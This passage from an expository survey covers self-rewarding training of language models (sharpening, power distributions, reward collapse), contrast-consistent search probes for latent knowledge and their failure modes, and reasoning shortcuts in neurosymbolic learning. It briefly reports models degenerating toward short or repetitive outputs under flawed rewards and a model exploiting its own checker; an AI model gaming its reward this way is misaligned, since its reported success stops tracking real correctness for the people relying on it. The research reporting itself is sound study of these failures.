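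A fixed power rule can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose "B only" is the true world. Its weight rises from 0.32 to 0.34 at β = 2, because the rule takes weight from the two lightest worlds. As β increases further, its weight falls to 0.31 and eventually to zero. Moderate sharpening removes poor answers, but further sharpening also removes the good one unless it has the most weight. This can't be the whole explanation for language models, because the rewards they learn from are also flawed.

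Those flaws showed up when He and colleagues compared five rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. The researchers then adjusted four training settings, but nearly every combination still declined eventually. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

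They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident, but whether its preferred answer was correct did not change. In the other three, the preferred answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome in those cases depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct, and that response could differ from the one the model initially preferred.

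The timing of collapse depended mostly on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy (the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give) was close to zero by step 200, but a version of the model trained on worked reasoning examples stayed above 0.8 throughout. In both families, the less certain base model collapsed sooner.

He and colleagues turn this into a test that measures the model collapse step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. With settings chosen for speed, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than that training. The paper says the test needs no correct answers, but it defines reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with an answer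 key, so only the test's training works without correct answers.

### Why more problems can make training less stable

Collapse also depended on how many problems the model trained on. He and colleagues varied the number from 32 to 16,384 while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they ran the 32-problem and 512-problem settings three times each, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

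They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them, and agreement among the model's answers was approaching 100%. The model still improved on two sets of other competition problems. Test scores can therefore rise while the model converges on wrong answers to every problem it trains on.

He et al. suggest that a small training set leads the model to memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, but the same network answers them all. Training can therefore change something that affects every answer, such as a general preference for one answer.

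In Ding's simplest model, there are N yes-or-no problems, and the model samples three answers to each. If "yes" has probability p, the average update changes its log-odds in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, so each problem on its own moves towards the answer that is currently more likely. Now suppose that "yes" is more likely on half the problems and "no" on the other half, and that sampling noise shifts all of them slightly towards "yes". As long as the probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79, the push towards "yes" on the first half gets stronger and the push towards "no" on the second half gets weaker, so the shift grows. Outside that range, the net push is against the shift.

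The result is a race. Each problem supplies only 1/N of the training signal, so it takes longer to become confident when N is larger. The common shift receives a signal from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. It wins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) / (s²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, s is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. This agrees with the finding that less certain models collapse sooner. In Ding's simulations the critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740, and in one typical setting it was 536. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer.

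Ding tested the cause of collapse in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer had to judge whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. One version could not shift all its answers in the same direction, and never collapsed. When Ding restored the shared shift, collapse returned, and a strong enough shift caused it in almost every run. Predicting collapse from the initial network was harder. The best method was right in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk.

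Rewarding the transformer for giving a balanced mixture of answers across problems prevented it from collapsing into a single answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It became confident in a balanced pattern of answers that reflected its own features and was unrelated to the sums. The theorem assumes that each majority answer stays fixed, but here the majority answers changed without becoming more accurate.

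### Power distributions

The power rule has a direct counterpart in language models called the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power β and rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that this distribution is also the exact optimum of a form of reinforcement learning.

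Suppose the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability π that the original model gives it, and k is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model. The best new distribution is proportional to π × e^(reward/k), which becomes π^(1 + 1/k) when the reward is log π. So β = 1 + 1/k, and a penalty weight of 1/3 gives β = 4.

Tomihari and Sato also derive when sharpening helps. As β increases, the average of any measure of quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with log π under the current power distribution. If the measure is correctness, sharpening helps only while correct responses have a higher log-probability on average than incorrect ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that, in practice, the model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability.

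The experiments illustrate both cases. On 500 competition-style problems, sampling from the power distribution with β = 4 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 50.8% to 71.4%. The same method also raised the average log-probability of responses from a network with random weights, but that network's accuracy stayed at zero.

A method that uses less compute sharpens the choice of each token separately, and it reached 68.3%. It can't take into account that a token that looks good on its own can lead to continuations that are all improbable. The difference between the two methods resembles the difference between sharpening whole worlds and rounding single credences.

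Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening with training on task rewards, which tell the model whether its answer is correct. Both used the same reinforcement-learning procedure. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which started at 58.3%, on the same 500 problems:

| Training | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
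| Sharpening | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Task reward | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Sharpening, fixed response length | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Task reward, fixed response length | 65.8% | 65.8% |

The sharpening reward kept rising during training, so the optimiser was successfully increasing it but moving towards a bad optimum. Mittal and colleagues trace the collapse to the reward's preference for short responses, and the fixed-length rows support this explanation. Removing that preference prevented most of the decline but didn't close the gap with the task reward.

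A limited search for probable responses did better than full optimisation. Beam search, which keeps a few promising partial responses at each step, reached 69.2% without any training, more than the task reward achieved. But on harder competition problems with a stronger model, beam search and power sampling both did worse than ordinary sampling.

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for sharpening. Its method targets a power distribution and corrects for response length. Averaged over six tests, it beat training with correct answers on three models and came close on a fourth (42.17% against 42.38%). One of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 20.87% to 34.30%, compared with 32.75% when trained with correct answers.

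In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the same model with β = 1, which doesn't sharpen at all, but kept a penalty for responses that didn't present the final answer in the required format. That alone raised the average to 29.92%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining third is evidence that sharpening helped, on models whose earlier training had already made correct solutions fairly probable.

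The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. Mittal and colleagues' pure sharpening has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so its optimum is the single most probable response. Chen and colleagues sharpen only to a finite power and remove most of the bias towards brevity. Neither result is evidence that sharpening can correct a model whose most probable answers are false.

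### Can repetition overcome a poor start?

A theorem from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict He and colleagues' theorem, in which the initial favourite is permanent. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that when a model repeatedly rewards its own responses by their log-probability, the influence of a poor start decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

The two theorems use different measures of how good the start is. Fu and colleagues use κ₀, the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses, κ₀ is 1,000, which is a very poor start. If it gives a false answer a probability of 0.9 on every question, κ₀ is 1.11, close to the ideal value of 1. A start therefore counts as poor when the model is undecided, whether or not its answers are true.

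Their guarantee concerns how often the final model gives its *own* favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n samples each, this share of questions is at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach contains the ideal result of each update.
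- The favourite response always has a probability of at least c, on every question and in every round.
- The favourite's log-probability always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ.

The κ₀ term shrinks quickly as T grows. But the definition of c includes the starting model, so c can't be larger than that model's lowest confidence in a favourite response, and 1/√c is therefore at least √κ₀. Even when the κ₀ term disappears, the bound falls by at most half, and a very undecided start still weakens the guarantee through c. The theorem therefore gives less protection against a poor start than its authors suggest.

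The two results are compatible. He and colleagues assume that the majority answer stays fixed and conclude which answer wins. Fu and colleagues assume a clear favourite in every round and conclude that the model becomes confident in it, whichever response it is. Each exact update in their procedure raises the response probabilities to a power above 1, as the power rule does, so it never changes their order. Only errors from limited samples could make a different response the most probable, and the theorem does not show that those errors favour the truth.

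### Checking answers from outside

The outcome can depend on the truth if the reward does. He et al. call a reward external when it comes from something other than the model's confidence or agreement with itself, such as running a program against tests or checking a formal proof. Many problems are much harder to solve than to check, so such rewards may not need human labels.

Their experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Each model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct, and that verdict was the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with an entropy reward.

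Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The share of truly correct solutions rose throughout. A version of the smaller model that followed instructions better started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

This is a weaker form of external checking than a program that does the arithmetic, because the model still does the checking and can make mistakes. Unlike majority voting, however, it can reject a popular answer. If every sampled solution to a puzzle gives 23 when the target is 24, a correct check rejects them all, even though a majority vote would reward them.

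## A test case: contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search to recover what a language model has learned about the truth without relying on the answers it gives. The method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. Because the loss rewards only coherence and confidence, the method tests in practice which set of beliefs such a loss picks out when the activations come from a real model.

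### From a question to a credence

The method has six steps.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is correct.
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts. Otherwise the clearest difference within each pair would be the final word, and a probe could get a low loss by calling every "Yes" text true.
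4. Apply a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and converts the result z to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This gives a credence p for the "Yes" text and q for the "No" text.
5. Adjust the weights to minimise the loss given earlier, (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)², averaged over all the questions. Burns and colleagues did this from ten random starts and kept the probe with the lowest loss.
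6. Average p and 1 − q, which are two estimates of the same probability, and compare the result with 0.5.

This is the general loss, I(c) + λU(c), with negation as its only logical rule. A list of n questions gives 2n propositions and 2ⁿ worlds, because each pair must be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The coherent set for one pair is the line segment between those two points. The squared distance from (p, q) to the segment is (p + q − 1)²/2, so the first term of the loss is twice the incoherence. On the segment, q = 1 − p, so the second term is min(p, 1 − p)², one of the uncertainty penalties described earlier.

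The average in step 6 is also the first coordinate of the coherent point nearest to (p, q). If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the average is 0.75 and the nearest coherent point is (0.75, 0.25).

### Results on ordinary questions

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about everyday reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, the probes got 71.2% of the answers right. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe with labels, reached 83.7%.

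The probes could also do well when the model's answers got worse. In one experiment, the prompt began with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues caution that replacing the absurd answers with correct ones had a similar effect, so the model may have been confused by the unusual prompt instead of imitating its errors.

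Something was steering the probes towards the truth, and it can't have been the loss alone, which is equally low for every world.

### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this for contrast-consistent search in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Their first theorem concerns any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters:

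*The probe with p = h and q = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction is h.*

We prove this by substituting h for p and 1 − h for q in the loss. The first term becomes (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is zero. The second term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The average of p and 1 − q is (h + h)/2, which is h. Each choice of h corresponds to one of the 2ⁿ worlds, so this is the central result with negation as the only rule.

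A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, which means that no real probe has zero loss. The second theorem covers probes with any loss:

*For any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers.*

The construction uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to credences with the formula a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, so p ⊕ 0 is p and p ⊕ 1 is 1 − p. Let f be the probe's current answer to a question and g the answer we want, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The new credences are p ⊕ (f ⊕ g) and q ⊕ (f ⊕ g), which equal p and q if f and g agree, and 1 − p and 1 − q if they differ.

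Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 to "Are cats mammals? No", and we want it to answer no:

| Probe | p | q | Consistency term | Confidence term | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 (yes) |
| Transformed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 (no) |

The confidence term used here is a corrected one, the square of the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q. The original term, min(p, q)², rewards credences near 0 but not near 1. It would be 0.09 for the first row and 0.04 for the second, so the wrong answer about cats would have the lower loss. With the corrected term, the loss stays the same because the transformation only reorders the four numbers and changes the sign of p + q − 1. The same holds for every question, as long as the averaged prediction isn't exactly 0.5. For 100 questions, every possible list of answers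 therefore has a probe with the same loss as the original probe.

Both theorems are about which probes exist. They allow a probe's credences to be set separately for each question, whereas a linear probe has to use the same weights for every question and can produce only some of the possible lists of answers. Even if some choice of weights gives a false probe, training might never reach it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both points. The theorems undermine the claim that a low loss is evidence of truth, but training could still find the truth most of the time for other reasons, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

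### How a probe can learn "Banana"

The experiments used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. The main datasets were film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and short texts to classify by topic. Farquhar and colleagues trained each probe from 50 random seeds and reported the results for every seed. They compared the method with two standard ones that ignore the consistency rule: principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters.

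In the first experiment, half of the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Before these words were added, all three methods could use Chinchilla's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Adding the words reduced their accuracy at this to about 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means now sorted the reviews by their last word. The results of contrast-consistent search depended on the random seed, and many of its probes identified the last word with 100% accuracy.

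This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give the two texts the same credence, which violates the consistency rule. The probe has to detect a combination:

| Last word | Sentiment stated in the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

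The output is now opposite for the two texts in each pair, as in the first theorem. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains why normalisation doesn't prevent this. Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts, but the combination is equally common in both. The paper also cites evidence that language models have separate directions for such combinations. A linear probe can therefore express at least some of the theorem's false solutions, and in this experiment training found one.

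The effect was weaker elsewhere. On the topic dataset, principal component analysis and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla's activations, and the instruction-trained T5 was more resistant to the effect in general. The ordinary T5 had a different problem on the topic dataset, where logistic regression could solve the task from its activations but every unsupervised method performed at about chance. The truth can therefore be present in the activations without being salient enough for unsupervised methods to find.

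### Alice's opinions

Real datasets are unlikely to end in "Banana" or "Shed", so the second experiment added more natural text to the prompt. It described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes trained on Chinchilla's activations predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time the result was mostly the same across random seeds. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

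Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word describing Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. That match is another exclusive-or, which a model can compute without representing Alice's beliefs.

The prompt in their third experiment never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. Instead, it gave examples in which she classified texts correctly unless they were about a company, when she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the Chinchilla probes gave her wrong answer. They remained accurate on other topics, so checking their answers there would not have revealed the problem. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the correct answers.

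Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most contrast-consistent probes classified the company texts correctly and none consistently followed Alice. Principal component analysis classified all the company texts correctly. The model's own answers did follow her, and their accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. As Burns and colleagues had hoped, the activations revealed the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one. Laurito and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent Alice's opinion less clearly, in which case the method's success here may not carry over to larger ones.

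### Changing only the instructions

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt's instructions without adding a distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid myths, whether or not it attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". A developer could reasonably have chosen any of these prompts. The differences were less systematic for the two T5 models.

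Laurito and colleagues found the TruthfulQA results too variable to support a conclusion and considered many of its questions ambiguous. They repeated the test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. Contrast-consistent search scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor prompt. Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, scored 81% with all three. The activations therefore contained equally usable information about the truth with all three prompts, and the instructions affected only how easily a method without labels could find it.

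### Consistency or salience?

The fifth experiment compared answers from contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis. The two methods agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency rule contributes little, but agreement alone is weak evidence. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions if their errors were independent, and on more if they tended to get the same questions wrong.

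The accuracies, however, support the same conclusion. In the original experiments, principal component analysis scored 70.1% and contrast-consistent search scored 71.2%. In tests by Fry and colleagues, principal component analysis scored higher, with 73.1% against 71.1%.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, provide more direct evidence by training probes with only one term of the loss. They used activations from Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which the full method worked well. These are the lowest and highest average accuracies across the datasets:

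| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 87–100% |
| Confidence only | 81–100% |
| Consistency only | 60–70% |

A direction along which the activations hardly vary satisfies the consistency term easily, because both credences stay near 0.5 and add up to about 1. The confidence term requires credences near 0 and 1, so it pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. It therefore selects salient features as well as preventing hedging. Truth is often one of the most salient features in contrast pairs, because the pairs hold almost everything else constant. This probably explains most of the method's success on ordinary questions.

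The consistency term can still matter. Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on the activations at the full stop after the answer. With these activations, principal component analysis scored only 51% to 56% on three of their nine datasets, while contrast-consistent search typically scored 92% to 98%. The direction with the most variation apparently did not track truth, and the consistency term helped the probe avoid that direction.

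Requiring consistency doesn't help when a feature more salient than truth is also consistent. Contrast-consistent search averaged 59% accuracy on COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects of an everyday event. Schouten and Bloem looked for directions with high consistency relative to their variation. The strongest one separated unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. The second strongest predicted the correct choice 70% of the time. Nobody had added the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant events to the data as a distraction. Their method can show a developer that several directions stand out, but not which one tracks the truth.

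### Where labels came in

Even if a probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly, the loss doesn't determine which side is true. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the added constant turns p into 1 − p and q into 1 − q, and the corrected loss stays the same. The developer needs one more bit of information to tell which side is true, and every answer depends on that bit.

Burns and colleagues took that bit from the test labels. They calculated the accuracy with each side as "true" and kept the higher figure, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% accurate. Other researchers have evaluated the method in the same way. This scoring makes the usual 50% baseline misleading, because even a random direction tends to correlate somewhat with the truth, and a negative correlation counts as a success. In tests by Fry and colleagues, probes with random weights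 averaged 63.9%, only seven points below contrast-consistent search. Probes trained with labels reached 86.7%.

Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so the statement that both are true must be false. The "false" side is then the one where the probe puts that combined statement. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the probe classifies them correctly. Even then, if the probe had learned Alice's opinions, the procedure would show which statements Alice believes, not whether she is right.

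In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance the data so that each option was correct half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) shows that the method can fail when the training set is unbalanced.

Normalisation can remove part of the truth signal when "yes" and "no" are not correct equally often. Suppose that the activations contain a direction with the value 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If "yes" is correct for half of the questions, normalisation changes nothing along this direction, and the two texts in each pair differ by 2. If "yes" is correct for 90%, the "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. Normalisation subtracts these averages, which leaves a difference of 0.4 for the questions where "yes" is correct and 3.6 for the others. The mean squared difference falls from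 4 to 1.44, so the truth becomes less salient compared with other features. If "yes" is always correct, the difference disappears. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't balance the data, and can't easily tell how much of the truth signal normalisation has removed.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method by removing distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel whatever distinguishes the texts, including which one is true, and keep whatever they share, such as the word "Banana". They then used a clustering program to group pairs with similar averages, and normalised each group separately.

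In the "Banana" group, all the texts with the label "positive" have the same value for the distracting combination, so subtracting their average removes it. Whether those texts are true varies from review to review, so that feature remains.

These are the results for film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Method | Random words, usual normalisation | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, usual normalisation | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
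|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component analysis | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair closed much, but not all, of the gap. The repair also usually helped on the five other models, but it made results worse for one of them, Phi-2, in the experiment with Alice. That experiment was also a less severe test than the original, because with the usual normalisation most of the Mistral-7B probes performed at about chance and only a few followed Alice.

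Cluster normalisation works only if the distracting feature is unrelated to the truth. If nearly all the reviews ending in "Banana" were positive, normalising them as a group would remove most of the truth signal along with the effect of the word, just as normalisation does in an unbalanced dataset. Cluster normalisation also made almost no difference to the results with the three sets of instructions, where there was no distracting feature.

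Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what a person it is simulating would say. Burns had suggested that few enough features would behave like truth that people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. A better probe wouldn't remove these other features. Requiring answers to follow more rules of logic might not exclude them either, since other people's beliefs can also be consistent.

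## How far more logical rules narrow the choice

Contrast-consistent search uses a single rule, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. A designer could also check conjunctions, implications and arithmetic, which would exclude more false answers. But the extra rules single out the true set of answers only if together they settle every question on the list.

### What an extra rule removes

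In the railway example, the rule for conjunctions leaves only four worlds for A, B and "A and B", and no other rule of logic removes any of those four. The designer could add "A or B", "A implies B" and "exactly one of A and B is true", which makes six propositions and 64 possible assignments. But A and B determine the truth values of the other four, so there are still only four worlds.

Ruling out any of the four worlds takes information about railways. Suppose the line can open this year only if the builders work so much overtime that the project goes over budget. The rule "if the line opens this year, it costs more than planned" then removes the world (1, 0, 0). The other three worlds satisfy the rule, so they remain corners of a smaller coherent set. A reward for coherence and confidence still gives all three the same score.

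The same reasoning applies to any set of rules. A rule removes only the worlds in which it is false, so a false world that satisfies every rule stays, however many rules there are. To remove every false world, the rules must together imply the truth value of every proposition on the list. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, point out that adding rules can remove solutions but never create them. Adding rules therefore does no harm as long as they are all true, but even one false rule removes the true world.

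Implications are especially easy to satisfy, because a model can do so by never asserting the "if" part. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) illustrates this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits without any labelled examples of a 6. Instead, it gets the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network that never classifies an upside-down image as a 9 satisfies this rule without learning anything about 6s.

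### Questions that deduction can settle

For some questions, the rules are enough to determine the answers. For example, there are eight ways to assign true (1) or false (0) to the statements "7 × 8 = 56", "7 × 8 = 54" and "7 × 8 is an even number", and the axioms of arithmetic allow only (1, 0, 1). The designer doesn't need to know these answers in advance, because the same axioms apply to every multiplication.

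A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof from such axioms only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted step. If it accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true in every world that satisfies the axioms, and the designer can set the credence in it to 1. If it accepts a proof of the negation, the designer can set that credence to 0. Either result works like a correct label, but nobody has to know the answer beforehand, and a model's confidence in a false statement doesn't help a proof of it pass.

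The checker needs a proof to check, and finding one can be very hard. People also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program can list them, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

A famous undecided statement is the continuum hypothesis, which holds that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. If those axioms are consistent, they remain so whether a mathematician adds the hypothesis or its negation, so a mathematician cannot choose between the two by checking for consistency.

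Whether the railway line opens this year is a contingent question: logic and mathematics allow either answer. A proof that it will open would need premises such as "the tunnels are finished", and someone would have to find out whether those are true. The same is true of most forecasts, medical diagnoses and accounts of past events. More logical rules can reveal which of these beliefs conflict, but they still leave several consistent sets.

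### Right outputs from wrong concepts

Neurosymbolic learning has many examples of rules that allow several solutions. A network recognises concepts in its input, such as a red light, and fixed rules then turn those concepts into an output. Developers often label only the outputs, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network can then get every output right while misidentifying the concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

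*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light ahead. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. Even training data with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not expose the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then take a pedestrian in the road for a red light and drive on.

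In the exclusive-or task described earlier, where the label records only whether two bits differ, flipping both bits is one of several shortcuts. Here it is beside another:

| True bits | Do they differ? | Shortcut 1: flip both bits | Shortcut 2: only two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Yes | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | No | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

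Both shortcuts give the correct answer in every row, although the first misreads every bit and the second misreads half of them.

A theorem in the same survey counts these shortcuts. Write g for the true concepts in an input and β(g) for the output that the rules derive from them. Let α be a reading, which replaces the true concepts g with the concepts α(g) that the network reports. The theorem is then:

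*The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable readings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, minus 1.*

The 1 is the correct reading. The theorem assumes that an input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the output. It counts only readings that assign definite concepts to each input. Some methods also let a network mix several shortcuts, and some researchers deliberately keep it uncertain between them.

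Suppose the network can learn any reading and the training data contain every combination of concepts. If M combinations lead to the same output, the network can report each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. The exclusive-or task has two such groups of two, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Groups can be much larger in arithmetic. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) points out that nine pairs of digits add up to 10. That group alone multiplies the number of readings by 9⁹, or about 387 million.

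The network's design can remove most of these shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, only the double flip remains of the 15 exclusive-or shortcuts. With digit sums, no shortcut remains if the same network reads both digits and the training data include every pair, because the sum of two identical digits determines the digit. For example, two 4s must add up to 8, so the network has to read a 4 as 4.

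### Two examples with digit sums

Real training data may not include every pair. Takemura and Inoue use a benchmark that has only the digits from 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads a 2 as x, it has to read a 3 as 5 − x and a 4 as 6 − x. The only available readings are 0 to 4, so x can be 2, 3 or 4:

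| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut with x = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut with x = 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the rule that different digits must get different readings is enough here to leave only the correct reading. The second row fails because it gives both 2 and 4 the reading 3, and the third fails because it gives both 1 and 3 the reading 1. The designer could write this rule without looking at any image.

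The same rule, that different digits must get different readings, isn't enough in an example from Takemura and colleagues. The example uses the digits from 0 to 3 and two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The network can read the digits in the first sum as 0 and 3 or as 1 and 2, in either order, which makes four possibilities. The other two digits then go to the second sum, in either order, so eight assignments satisfy both the sums and the rule.

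Requiring the network to read a 1 as 1 would reduce the eight readings to two, and requiring it to read a 0 as 0 would leave only the correct one. But these requirements are labels written as rules. Takemura and colleagues propose a repair procedure that adds such requirements until no shortcut remains. On the benchmark with digits 0 to 4, one requirement was enough. On a driving benchmark with 21 concepts, the procedure added 21, so the designer had to supply the correct value of every concept.

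### How hard it is to check for shortcuts

It would be useful to know before training whether a set of rules leaves only one solution, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding this is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a shortcut can quickly show that it satisfies the rules. But no known method can always quickly confirm that there is no shortcut, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. Deciding whether credences are coherent is also hard, but in that problem a positive answer is the one that is easy to check.

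The proof starts with any logical formula and builds a set of rules around it. These rules have one known solution, plus one shortcut for every way of making the formula true. Checking that there are no shortcuts therefore means checking that the formula can never be true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. Counting the shortcuts means counting the ways of making the formula true. That problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are easy to check one by one.

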